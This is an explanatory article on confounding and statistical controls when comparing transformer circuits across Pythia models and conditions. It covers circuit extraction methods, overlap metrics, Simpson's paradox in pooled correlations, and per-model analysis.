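# Confounding and controls when comparing circuits across models and conditions

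## What is compared when two circuits are compared?

Mechanistic interpretability studies how the parts of a trained neural network produce its output. Much of the work on language models concerns circuits. A circuit is a small set of components, with the connections between them, that recovers most of the network's performance on one narrow task, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. Early studies each described one circuit in one model. Researchers now also compare circuits for rare and common words, circuits halfway through training and at the end, and circuits in smaller and larger models.

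One reason to compare circuits across models is practical. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, point out that if similar circuits form in different models, findings from small models carry over to large ones, and that otherwise every model needs its own investigation. But two circuits can differ for reasons unrelated to how the models compute, such as the definition of a circuit, the software that extracts it or the choice of models.

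### The graph inside a transformer

Nearly all of this work deals with transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP block, a small feed-forward network that processes each token position separately. Neither overwrites the vector. Both add to it, so that in the notation of Rai and colleagues the vector for token *i* after layer *l* is

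h_i^l = h_i^(l−1) + a_i^l + f_i^l,

where *a* is the output of the attention heads and *f* the output of the MLP block. This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

Each component adds its output to a running sum, so whatever a component adds in layer 2 is still there in layer 20, and each component receives the output of every component in earlier layers. Each connection from one component to a later one is an edge. Pythia-70m, a small open research model, has six layers, each with eight heads and one MLP block. The heads and MLP block in a layer work in parallel and do not receive each other's outputs, so the nine components of the first layer have one input each (the token vector), those of the second have ten, those of the third have nineteen, and so on. That makes 1,269 edges,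 and another 55 run into the output, for a total of 1,324.

The total number of edges in a model depends on how one draws the graph. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives 32,491 edges for GPT-2 small. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives 11,467 for Pythia-160m, which also has twelve layers of twelve heads. Almost none of the gap comes from differences between the models. Both totals come out exactly if the GPT-2 count treats the three inputs of an attention head (query, key and value) as separate and the Pythia count treats them as one. Keeping "1% of the edges" therefore means something different in each paper.

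### Patching and ablation

Activation patching is the standard technique for testing whether a component matters. It takes three runs of the model. The clean run uses a prompt such as "The capital city of France is" and stores every component's output, called its activation. The corrupt run does the same with Italy in place of France. The patch run repeats one of these runs with a single activation swapped in from the other. Noising puts a corrupt activation into the clean run. If this makes "Paris" less likely, the model needed that component. Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupt run. If this brings "Paris" back, that component was enough to restore the answer.

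Noising and denoising can pick out different components for the same behaviour in the same model. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a toy case in which a neuron responds to "Nobel Peace" and an attention head supplies the "Nobel" part. Noising finds the two words, the head and the neuron, since breaking any of them breaks the behaviour. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring it is enough to restore the behaviour. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) cautions more generally that showing a set of components is sufficient to shift the output does not establish that the model needs that set, or that no other set would do.

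Ablation switches off a component or an edge by replacing its value with another. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average over many prompts, and resample ablation uses the value from a corrupted prompt. Zeros can push the network into a state that never occurred in training, and performance may then fall for reasons unrelated to the component's function. Averages cause a milder version of the same problem. For example, if a component's activations lie on a circle, their mean is at the centre, where no real activation falls. Resampling uses only values that the network does produce, but it requires a well-matched corrupted prompt for every clean one.

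The choice of what replaces a removed activation can change which circuit a researcher finds. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) tested their method on tiny transformers compiled to run a known algorithm. The method recovered the correct circuit perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when it replaced them with corrupted activations. For language tasks, however, the researchers prefer corrupted activations.

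### From a full graph to a circuit

Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC) starts from the whole graph and a threshold τ that the researcher sets. Working back from the output, it takes the edges into each component one at a time and replaces what flows along the edge with its value from the corrupted prompt. It then measures how far the model's output has moved from the original using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree. ACDC removes the edge if the replacement raises the divergence by less than τ, and keeps it otherwise. For a task about years in GPT-2 small, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges.

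ACDC prunes edges greedily, and each removal changes what the next test measures. Suppose two routes through the network can each produce the behavior. Removing the first has little effect because the second takes over, but the second is then indispensable. The order of the tests and small differences in the data determine which route ends up in the circuit, so ACDC can return different edges for the same model and task.

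ACDC also needs a separate pass through the model for every edge it tests, which is slow. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the tests with an estimate, edge attribution patching (EAP). The score of an edge from component *u* to component *v* is

(z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v L,

the change in *u*'s output between the clean and the corrupted prompt, multiplied by the gradient of the loss *L* with respect to *v*'s input. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores of all edges, and the researcher keeps the *k* edges with the largest absolute scores. This is a straight-line approximation, and a crude one. On a task about completing code documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between EAP scores and the effects of real patching (R² = 0.27), even though EAP did well at recovering circuits that people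 had found by hand.

An edge can also matter a great deal and still have a gradient near zero at the clean prompt. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna and colleagues introduced, averages the gradient over several points (five in their experiments) on the line from the corrupted input to the clean one, so an edge whose gradient is near zero at one end can still get a non-negligible score.

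Which extraction method is best remains open. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that EAP-IG did best on average across their tasks and models. Makou and colleagues found that on a copying task, in the four larger Pythia models they used, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2 to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79 to 99%. They attribute this to ranking edges one by one, which can return a disconnected set. The results do not strictly conflict, since the benchmark measures differences in the model's raw scores over many circuit sizes and the copying study measures correct answers at one size. Whichever method is used, it has to stay fixed when circuits are compared, because the two methods' edge sets overlapped by only 0.28 to 0.60 on identical models and data, where 1 means identical.

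### Scores for one circuit, and for two

A circuit is worth studying only if it is faithful, meaning that it behaves like the model it came from. Hanna and colleagues compute faithfulness as (m − b′)/(b − b′), where *b* is the whole model's score on clean prompts, *b′* is its score on corrupted prompts, and *m* is the circuit's score with all other edges corrupted. If the model scores 3 on clean prompts and −1 on corrupted ones, a circuit that scores 2.4 has a faithfulness of 3.4/4, or 0.85, the minimum they aim for. Makou and colleagues use the same word for the KL divergence between model and circuit, which is lower when the two match more closely, so readers have to check whether a high value is good or bad.

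Sufficiency is the accuracy that remains when only the circuit is intact. The test of necessity ablates the circuit and leaves the rest intact; the closer accuracy falls to zero, the more the model depended on the circuit's edges. Edge fraction is the share of the graph's edges that the circuit keeps. Each test of behaviour has a strict and a lenient form. The strict form, edge-level evaluation, leaves intact only the edges the method selected. The lenient form, source-level evaluation, leaves intact every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge, so it keeps many edges the method had pruned.

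Researchers usually measure the overlap of two circuits with Jaccard similarity, the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number that occur in at least one of them. If one circuit consists of edges *a, b, c, d, e, f* and another of *a, b, c, d, g, h*, they share four of eight edges, so the similarity is 4/8 = 0.5, although each circuit shares two thirds of its edges with the other. If the second circuit instead has twelve edges, including all six from the first, the similarity is 6/12, again 0.5, so the score alone doesn't show whether the circuits partly overlap or one contains the other.

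Circuit size also affects how similar two circuits are by chance. If each keeps a random fraction *p* of the edges, their expected Jaccard similarity is about p/(2 − p). That is 0.18 at the 31% of edges that ACDC kept on average in Pythia-70m, and 0.014 at the 2.8% it kept in Pythia-1.4b. A similarity of 0.4 is therefore about twice the chance level in Pythia-70m but about 28 times the chance level in Pythia-1.4b. Jaccard similarity over edges is not defined between models of different shape, because the edge from head 3 in layer 2 to head 5 in layer 4 of one network has no counterpart in the other.

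Overlap is also a poor guide to behaviour. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP and EAP-IG circuits both shared many components with circuits from full patching experiments, but the EAP circuits were clearly less faithful on several tasks.

### The tasks and the Pythia models

A few tasks recur throughout this literature, mainly because small models can do them and because each prompt has an obvious corrupted twin.

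| Task | Example prompt | Correct continuation | Corrupted twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal sequence copying | stone river candle lamp … stone river candle | lamp | Random words replace the second "stone river candle" |
| Indirect object identification | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to | Mary | A third name replaces the second "John" |
| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17 | Any number from 42 to 99 | The start year becomes 1701 |
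| Subject-verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are | "key" replaces "keys" |

Copying has the advantage that it doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so a researcher can use any vocabulary without changing the task. In the version that Makou and colleagues use, the prompt contains five tokens followed by a target, then ten unrelated tokens, then the same five tokens again, and the model has to produce the target.

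The models are very often from the Pythia suite, which Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built for this kind of research. It comes in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All sizes were trained on the same public text in the same order, and the suite includes 154 checkpoints for each model, which are copies of the weights saved from the start of training to the end. Researchers can therefore follow a circuit through training or across model sizes, and can count how often each token occurred in the training text. The models are small by 2026 standards, and findings about them may not hold for the systems people use daily.

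The models were trained on identical data, but they differ in more than size. The table lists the layers and heads from Biderman and colleagues next to the edge counts and ACDC thresholds from Makou and colleagues.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Edges in graph | Threshold τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 6 | 8 | 1,324 | 0.00158 |
| Pythia-160m | 12 | 12 | 11,467 | 0.00063 |
| Pythia-410m | 24 | 16 | 80,581 | 0.00025 |
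| Pythia-1b | 16 | 8 | 10,009 | 0.00158 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 24 | 16 | 80,581 | 0.00063 |

### The comparison as a grid

A comparison can be laid out as a grid, where each row is a model and each column is a condition whose effect on circuits is being tested. Each cell holds several draws, and for each draw the researcher samples fresh prompts and extracts a circuit. Makou and colleagues used five models, five conditions and three draws per cell, which gave 75 circuits. Four of the conditions were bands of tokens, from rare to very common in the training text, and the fifth was a control that mixed the bands in natural proportions.

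A confounder is a factor that varies with the one under study and also affects the outcome, so we cannot tell from the data which of the two made the difference. For instance, rare words tend to be longer and more often capitalised. If Makou and colleagues had drawn rare and common tokens without controlling for this, a gap between columns might have reflected capitalisation. They therefore used only lowercase words and matched their lengths across frequency bands, which left 703 tokens in each band.

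Researchers cannot control the rows in that way, because each row is an entire trained network. Going from Pythia-70m to Pythia-1.4b changes the number of parameters, the layers, the heads, the graph and the skill at the task. The smallest model copies correctly on 30 to 67% of prompts, depending on the band, and the other four on at least 92.9%. A researcher with five rows therefore cannot vary scale alone. The extraction settings also differ between rows. Makou and colleagues chose the threshold τ for each model on the control condition and then applied it to every column. The threshold therefore cannot explain a difference within a row, but it can explain one between rows, since moving to the next threshold on their scale changed circuit size by a factor of two to three.

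Each checkpoint gets its own row, because steps 1,000 and 143,000 of one Pythia run have the same graph but different weights and very different abilities. Each extraction run is one draw within a cell. If there is only one draw per cell, any accident of sampling or pruning becomes part of the difference between columns and looks like an effect of the condition.

Researchers can use such a grid to answer two separate questions. The first is whether the condition changes the circuit inside a given model, which they can test by comparing cells along a row and judging the differences against the spread of draws within a cell. The second is whether the models differ from one another, which requires comparing cells down a column. Differences found this way can be attributed only to the networks as a whole, unless the set of models is large and varied enough to separate the effects of size and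 training. A correlation over all 75 circuits at once addresses neither question, because it mixes differences between rows with differences between columns. It can even produce Simpson's paradox, in which an association in the pooled data reverses inside the individual models.

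## How does pooling circuits from several models create false associations?

Suppose a researcher extracts several circuits from each of several models, measures two properties of every circuit, and plots all the points together. If the models differ on both properties, the points form clusters, one per model. A line fitted through the clusters can be steep even when the points within each cluster trend the other way or show no trend. The line describes differences between models, but readers can easily mistake it for a fact about circuits, such as that circuits with more edges share more of them across conditions.

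### Covariance between and within models

Two properties covary when circuits that are above average on one tend to be above average on the other. Let x_ij and y_ij be the two properties of circuit *j* from model *i*, let x̄_i and ȳ_i be the averages for that model, and let x̄ and ȳ be the averages over all circuits. If model *i* contributes n_i circuits, then

Σ_i Σ_j (x_ij − x̄)(y_ij − ȳ) = Σ_i n_i (x̄_i − x̄)(ȳ_i − ȳ) + Σ_i Σ_j (x_ij − x̄_i)(y_ij − ȳ_i).

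Dividing the left side by the number of circuits gives the total covariance. The first sum on the right depends only on the model averages and is the between-model part. The last sum depends only on how each circuit differs from its own model's average and is the within-model part. The cross terms vanish because these differences add up to zero within each model. The equation holds for any data, so a researcher who has the pooled circuits can always calculate both parts.

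In the following invented example, *x* is the edge fraction in percent, and *y* is the percentage of a circuit's edges that also occur in the circuits for every other condition.

| Model | Circuit 1 | Circuit 2 | Circuit 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (30, 66) | (31, 65) | (32, 64) | (31, 65) |
| B | (12, 39) | (13, 38) | (14, 37) | (13, 38) |
| C | (3, 17) | (4, 16) | (5, 15) | (4, 16) |

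Within each model, *y* falls by one point whenever *x* rises by one, so the correlation is exactly −1. Across all nine circuits, *x* averages 16 and *y* averages 39.67. The between-model part of the sum of cross-products is therefore 3 × (15 × 25.33 + 3 × 1.67 + 12 × 23.67) = 2,007. Each of the three models contributes −2 to the within-model part, so the total is 2,007 − 6 = 2,001. Dividing this by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares, 1,140 for *x* and 3,620 for *y*, gives a pooled correlation of 2,001/2,031.5, or about +0.985.

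Within each model, larger circuits have a smaller share of common edges, but someone who saw only the pooled figure would conclude the opposite. Model A has the highest values for both circuit size and share of common edges, and model C has the lowest. These differences between models are so large that the within-model pattern has almost no influence on the pooled figure. The models' average edge fractions range from 4 to 31, while circuits from the same model differ by at most 2.

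Rank correlations are no safer. Spearman's correlation replaces each value with its position in the sorted list, which limits the influence of extreme values but leaves the clusters in place. In the example it is +0.8. More generally, suppose that *k* models contribute equal numbers of circuits, that the models fall in the same order on both properties, and that their circuits do not overlap. The pooled Spearman correlation is then approximately

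1 − 1/k² + w/k²,

where *w* is the average rank correlation inside the models. With five models this is 0.96 + 0.04*w*. Since *w* can only lie between −1 and 1, the pooled figure must lie between 0.92 and 1, whatever the circuits do inside the models.

### A study with five models and four frequency bands

Makou and colleagues asked whether a model copies rare words with a different circuit than common ones. They counted how often each token occurs in Pythia's training text and grouped the tokens into frequency bands. In each band, the most frequent token is about 3.5 times as frequent as the least frequent. The 75 circuits do not include the band of rarest words, which the researchers analysed separately because only 97 of its tokens were lowercase words.

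The researchers used only lowercase words of matched length and excluded word fragments and words with accented letters. When a word is a single token, the model's input does not include its number of letters, but length correlates with other properties of tokens, so matching it is a reasonable precaution. Every token in a prompt came from the same band, including the random tokens in the corrupted twin. For each draw, they sampled new tokens and generated 1,500 prompts, of which they kept 225 for testing. Rare and common words still differ in meaning and in the words they tend to appear with.

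They chose each model's ACDC threshold, τ, on the control condition. They tried eleven values between 0.01 and 0.000001 and kept those for which no other value gave a circuit that was both smaller and closer to the full model. They then narrowed these to values whose circuits preserved at least 80% of the model's accuracy and were roughly the size they expected for that model, and a person picked one.

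The expected size was different for each model. So was the number of prompts that ACDC actually used, which fell from 256 in the two smallest models to 64 in the largest because GPU memory was limited. Part of any difference in circuit size between two models therefore comes from the researchers' settings.

### Correlations that come from the models

The study measures each circuit's universal fraction, the share of its edges that occur in the circuits for all five conditions. Universal fraction and edge fraction have a Spearman correlation of 0.96 across the pooled circuits, but the correlation within individual models averages only 0.01.

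The averages for each model, listed in the table in order of edge fraction, explain the gap. For the last column, Makou and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise the frequency band from the model's activations at each layer. The column gives the depth at which the probe did best, from 0 at the bottom of the network to 1 at the top.

| Model | Edge fraction | Universal fraction | Depth of best probe |
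|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 30.9% | 73.7% | 0.50 |
| Pythia-160m | 12.3% | 50.7% | 0.56 |
| Pythia-1b | 9.1% | 38.9% | 0.94 |
| Pythia-410m | 4.4% | 36.4% | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 2.8% | 27.2% | 0.96 |

The models rank in the same order on edge fraction and universal fraction. By the formula above, five models ranked this way produce a pooled correlation of 0.96 when the two fractions are unrelated within each model. The published figure is therefore what one would expect from the order of the models alone.

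Universal fraction and the layer of the best probe have a pooled correlation of −0.961 but an average within-model correlation of −0.12. Here too, the pooled correlation comes from how the models rank on the two measures. The models whose circuits share fewer edges across conditions are also those in which the frequency band is easiest to recognise near the top of the network. This is not evidence that one property affects the other.

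Such correlations are easy to find because most of the measures change with model size. Makou and colleagues computed 26 measures, and 22 correlated significantly with size across the pooled circuits. Two measures that both change with size will usually correlate with each other.

In the same study, the correlation between circuit size and accuracy across all 75 circuits is −0.46 when size is the fraction of edges kept and +0.59 when it is the number of edges kept. Within one model, the two measures are proportional because the total number of edges is fixed, so they must give the same correlation. The signs differ in the pooled data only because the models' graphs differ in size. A researcher could therefore use the same data to report that more accurate circuits are smaller or that they are larger, depending on the measure.

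### How much the reversal counts prove

Makou and colleagues also counted how often pooled and within-model correlations disagree. They sorted their measures into structural ones, which describe the graph, functional ones, which describe performance, and representational ones, which describe the activations. They then paired measures from different groups and reported Simpson's paradox in a majority of the pairs:

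| Pairing | Pairs flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Structural with functional | 47 of 80 | 59% |
| Structural with representational | 66 of 80 | 83% |
| Representational with functional | 40 of 64 | 63% |

These counts are weaker evidence than they look. The main text describes the flagged correlations as ones that reverse or disappear within models, but the appendix defines the flag as a reversal of sign. If the true correlation within models is zero, the sign of the estimate is due to chance and will disagree with the pooled sign about half the time. On that basis, we would expect around 40, 40 and 32 flagged pairs without any real reversals, and only the count of 66 is far above what we would expect.

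The within-model correlations are noisy because this analysis left out the control condition, so each model contributed only twelve circuits. With twelve independent observations and no real association, a Spearman correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.30, and an average over five models has one of about 0.13. The average of −0.12 for universal fraction and probe layer is therefore within one standard deviation of zero. It is equally compatible with a modest negative association, so the data do not rule out an association within the models.

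It is also unclear which signs the flag compares. In four of the six flagged pairs listed in the appendix, the pooled correlation and the average within-model correlation have the same sign (in one pair, they are −0.961 and −0.12), so the flag cannot depend on the sign of the average. If a pair is flagged when most of the five models have the opposite sign to the pooled correlation, the rate expected by chance is still one half. If one such model is enough, the expected rate is 31 in 32, and all three counts are below it.

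The pairs are also not independent. The study uses edge fraction as a structural measure and circuit size fraction as a functional one, but these are the same quantity, with a correlation of 1.000 pooled and within models. This quantity's correlation with the probe layer, −0.953 pooled and −0.05 within models, therefore appears in two of the three counts. All 224 pairs come from 26 measures, so one unusual measure can add eight or more flags at once, and an ordinary significance test on the counts would be invalid.

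Averaging over models can hide real associations too. The published averages for the five conditions give a rank correlation between circuit size and circuit accuracy of +0.9 in Pythia-70m and −0.9 in Pythia-160m. Their mean is zero, although the association is strong in both models. In Pythia-70m, common words have larger circuits and much higher accuracy. In Pythia-160m, their accuracy is also higher, but their circuits are smaller. Reports of a mean within-model correlation near zero should therefore always include each model's value.

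The pooled correlations are still unreliable, because the order of the models is enough to produce them and the sign of one depends on whether size is measured as a count or a fraction. But citing the counts as 153 separate cases of Simpson's paradox would be a mistake.

### What a share of variance depends on

Makou and colleagues also divided the variance of each measure among the factors in the design. The variance share, or eta squared, is a factor's sum of squares divided by the total sum of squares. The table gives their results for edge fraction and circuit accuracy over all 75 circuits.

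| Factor | Edge fraction | Circuit accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 99.5% | 92.3% |
| Condition | under 0.1% | 3.4% |
| Model and condition together (interaction) | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| Draw | not listed separately | 0.1% |
| Residual | 0.1% | 0.7% |

A second analysis, without the control condition, gave nearly the same shares of the variance. The model accounted for 99.6% of the variance in edge fraction and 93.0% in circuit accuracy, while the condition accounted for under 0.1% and 3.0%. The model accounts for at least 75% of the variance in 25 of the 26 measures. The exception is a measure of whether removing the circuit destroys performance, which had almost no variance to divide because it was at or near its maximum in every circuit.

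Circuit size varies more with word frequency than the first row suggests. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits for the low-frequency band average 2,567 edges and those for the very-high-frequency band average 2,024, so the low-frequency circuits are about 27% larger. The difference is 9% in Pythia-160m, 14% in Pythia-1b and 21% in Pythia-410m.

These differences barely show in the variance shares, partly because the models are so far apart. A change from 3.2% to 2.5% of edges is large for Pythia-1.4b but tiny next to the gap between 2.8% and Pythia-70m's 30.9%. Pythia-70m also changes in the opposite direction, rising from 29.4% for the low band to 31.7% for the very high band. The condition's share reflects only the change that the models have in common, so this rise cancels much of the fall in the others. The rest of the condition's effect appears in the interaction, which is four times as large as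 the residual. Most of the small variance within models is therefore associated with the condition, but not in the same way in every model.

The condition's share of the variance depends on which models the researcher includes, even if the circuits stay the same. If we keep only Pythia-410m and Pythia-1.4b, whose graphs have the same number of edges, the condition accounts for between 11 and 12% of the variance in edge fraction, based on the published averages and standard deviations. The choice of models matters just as much for accuracy. Pythia-70m's circuits are right on only 42% of prompts on average, against 88 to 96% for the others, and Pythia-70m accounts for most of the variance. Without it, the condition's share of the variance between the published averages rises from 3.4% to about 27%.

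The share attributed to the model also includes the effect of the threshold, because each model has its own. In the control condition, moving the threshold one step would have changed Pythia-1.4b's circuit from 2,097 edges to either 3,770 or 1,197. Both changes are larger than the gap of 543 edges between the low and very high bands. Makou and colleagues describe the model factor as model scale, but they acknowledge that five models are too few to separate scale from graph shape or task skill.

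After correcting for the number of tests, Makou and colleagues found no significant difference in circuit size between conditions in any model (all p ≥ 0.064). Yet they list systematically larger low-frequency circuits among their main findings. The averages fit that description in the four larger models. In Pythia-1.4b, the gap of 543 edges is more than six times the standard deviation across draws in either band. But the corrected tests do not establish a systematic difference, and low-frequency circuits were not consistently larger when the researchers repeated the study on subject-verb agreement. In Pythia-160m they were smaller, with 92 edges against 109 for high-frequency ones.

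A p-value of 0.064 is also poor evidence that size does not change. The study compares bands mainly with the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks a model's fifteen circuits and checks whether some conditions have higher ranks than others. With three draws in each of five conditions, the test statistic cannot exceed 13.5, and it reaches that maximum only if no two conditions overlap. The whole-model accuracy of Pythia-70m reached it, and the corrected p-value was still 0.036. A large effect on circuit size can therefore fail to reach significance because two of the five conditions overlap. The test also ignores the order of the bands, so a steady trend from rare to common words gets no extra weight.

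The size of an effect is easier to interpret when it is given in the units of the circuit, such as 543 edges or 27%, together with the spread over draws. A variance share instead measures how much of the spread in this particular collection of circuits is associated with each factor.

### Does the warning apply to earlier studies?

Makou and colleagues conclude that pooling observations across model sizes can create spurious associations, and they recommend reporting both pooled and per-model statistics. This recommendation is sound, but their warning applies better to some of the three earlier studies they name as examples than to others.

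*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) compares how Gemma 2B, an open model from Google, makes verbs agree with their subjects in English and in Spanish. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that both circuits depend mainly on one attention head, which writes a signal for singular or plural that a small set of neurons in the last MLP blocks reads. When they used the direction found in English to change this signal in Spanish sentences, the verb switched between singular and plural. The main comparison is between two conditions within one model, so differences between models cannot have produced the result. Makou and colleagues acknowledge this elsewhere in their paper, describing the study as using a single model and a single extraction per language. The single extraction is a fair criticism, but it is unrelated to pooling. Ferrando and Costa-jussà also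 report similar behaviour in other Gemma models, but this replication does not depend on a correlation across models.

Another of the three, a 2025 paper by Mondorf and colleagues on circuits for editing strings, appears in the same overview under comparisons across tasks. Makou and colleagues describe it there as a study of which components the circuits for different operations share, without mentioning model size.

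In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) compared models of different sizes. They found that the circuits in larger models need more components and that circuit size correlates positively with model scale. This claim is intentionally about differences between models. There is no within-model correlation to compute, because a finished model has only one size. Removing the differences between models would remove the effect they set out to measure.

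Another weakness of claims relating circuit size to model size is that they depend on how circuit size is defined. In the copying study, the average number of edges is 409, 1,407, 3,581, 915 and 2,277 as the models grow from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gives a rank correlation of +0.5 with model size. The correlation for edge fraction is −0.9. A researcher could therefore conclude from the same five models that circuits grow with scale, by counting edges, or that they shrink, by measuring edges as a share of the graph.

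Pooling circuits can also overstate the evidence for an association. Makou and colleagues report that edge fraction falls with model size, with a p-value below 10⁻¹¹. That p-value is calculated as if the circuits were independent observations, but the fifteen circuits from Pythia-1b provide only one observation of a model with a billion parameters. The study has only five models, which can be ordered by edge fraction in 120 ways. Ten of these orders would give a rank correlation with size of at least 0.9, positive or negative, so a correlation that strong has a p-value of about 0.08. Sampling more circuits from the same models would make each model's average more precise but would not increase the number of models.

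### When pooling is legitimate

Pooling is appropriate when the question is about models. The researcher should then use one value per model, such as the average over its circuits, and use the number of models as the sample size. The resulting correlation describes the models in the sample and perhaps others like them, but it does not show what happens when a circuit changes within one model. Assuming that a correlation across groups also holds among the members of each group is called the ecological fallacy.

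If the question is about conditions or circuits, researchers can still combine data from several models if they first subtract each model's average from its values. In the invented example, this leaves nine points with the correct correlation of −1. Mixed-effects models and permutation within models use the same idea. Combining the deviations is useful when the association has the same direction in every model, because the larger sample makes the estimate more precise. It is misleading when the association differs between models. The association differs between Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, for example, so the combined figure may describe neither.

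Pooling raw values is less of a problem when the models differ only in their training seed, because there is no systematic difference in size or architecture to create an association. However, circuits from the same model are still related, and with only a few seeds the model averages can line up by chance, so it is still worth checking that the between-model and within-model associations agree.

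Pooling can also be legitimate for prediction, if the predictions are about the same models. Makou and colleagues tried to predict how much of the full model's accuracy a circuit retains. They pooled 60 circuits and tested predictions on each one after fitting to the rest. Together, their structural measures explained 71% of the variance in retained accuracy. The best single predictor was the share of edges that skip at least one layer. But this share is 62% in Pythia-70m and 89% in Pythia-410m and hardly varies within a model, so it mostly identifies which model a circuit comes from. When they fitted all the measures separately in each model, the predictions were worse than guessing that model's average, although a fit with only twelve circuits per model had little chance of succeeding.

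Holding out one circuit at a time also leaves eleven others from the same model in the fitting data. The 71% therefore indicates how well the method would do on another circuit from one of these five models. To test it on a new model, a researcher would have to hold out all the circuits from one model and predict them from the circuits of the other four.

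## Which statistical analysis separates the model from the condition?

The right analysis depends on whether a claim is about the models in the study or about models in general. A general claim needs enough models as well as enough circuits.

In their subject-verb agreement replication, Makou and colleagues extracted circuits from each of five Pythia models for nouns of low, medium and high frequency, matched for length, in three draws. They then tested every circuit on all three frequency bands. If a circuit contains machinery specific to its band, it should do better on that band than on the other two. The average advantage was 1.8, 0.2, 1.9, 0.8 and 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, in order of model size from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

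### What counts as one observation?

The unit of analysis is the level at which a researcher draws conclusions. In an example from *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), a researcher averages 20 runs per model, so the unit is the model even though each one contributed 20 observations. Counting each run as a separate unit would be pseudoreplication. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which researchers analyse 1,000 answers from one language model as if they came from 1,000 independent participants, which makes the confidence intervals far too narrow.

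Survey statisticians measure the problem with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to model evaluation:

DEFF = 1 + ρ(n − 1).

Here *n* is the number of observations per group and ρ is the correlation between observations from the same group. Suppose a researcher scores 200 attention heads in each of five models, and half the variance in the scores lies between models, so ρ = 0.5. The design effect is 100.5, and the 1,000 heads estimate the overall average about as precisely as ten independent heads would. Scoring more heads per model barely helps, because the effective number of independent heads cannot exceed the number of models divided by ρ, which is ten here.

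Some interpretability papers now state their unit of analysis. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats each prompt as one observation, because several answers to the same prompt are not independent. For one of its measurements, counting rows of data would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold. Another analysis in the same paper breaks this rule by counting 195 probes that come from only 75 prompts, as the paper acknowledges.

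For a claim about models in general, the data from the agreement study are the five advantages. All are positive. If the condition had no effect, each would be equally likely to fall on either side of zero, and all five would agree in direction with probability

2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625.

A two-sided sign test on five models cannot reach the usual threshold of 0.05, no matter how large the effect is or how many circuits each model contributes. Six models that all show an effect in the same direction would give p = 0.031. Five would give the same value in a one-sided test, but that test is legitimate only if the researchers predicted the direction in advance.

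A t-test also uses the sizes of the advantages. Their mean is 1.16 points with a standard error of 0.32, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.02 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 2.0. The smaller p-value depends on the extra assumption that advantages are normally distributed across models, and five values are too few to check it. Both tests also assume that the five models are independent, which is doubtful for models from one family.

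### Estimates for each model, side by side

The simplest analysis computes the effect separately in every model and lists the results. For conditions A and B in model *i*, the effect is

d_i = ȳ_iA − ȳ_iB,

with a standard error calculated from the draws in those two cells. This removes every difference between models, since each model serves as its own comparison. It assumes only that the draws within a model are independent, and it doesn't require the effect to be the same everywhere. The price is precision, because each estimate uses only a few circuits.

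Separate estimates for each model can show how little each one contributes to a pooled result. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) tried to predict from a model's internal vectors whether an attention sink was about to form. An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that attracts much of the attention even when it doesn't matter for the model's prediction. Yang and Song scored their predictions by average precision, which is 1 when every positive case ranks above every negative one. For sinks forming in the next layer, a summary of how the vectors vary raised the pooled score by 0.056 (95% interval 0.028 to 0.087).

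| Model | Gain in average precision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 | +0.203 | −0.033 to 0.951 |
| GLM-Z1 | +0.032 | −0.018 to 0.097 |
| Qwen2.5 | +0.007 | 0 to 0.020 |
| Qwen3 | −0.094 | −0.288 to 0.025 |

All four intervals include zero, and the GLM-4 estimate comes from only three positive cases, so Yang and Song describe the result as a pooled one, not as four replications. They also refitted the analysis four times, leaving out a different model each time, and the gain stayed positive. This rules out the possibility that a single model produced the result, but it doesn't establish the effect in any particular model.

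### Subtracting each model's mean

Subtracting each model's average, the remedy for misleading pooled correlations, is a form of fixed-effects analysis. Such an analysis describes the measurement from draw *d* in model *i* and condition *c* as

y_icd = α_i + β_c + ε_icd,

where α_i is the level of the model, β_c the effect of the condition and ε the remaining noise. In a balanced design, subtracting each model's mean removes α_i, and with it everything that stays constant within a model, such as its size, graph, extraction threshold and average skill.

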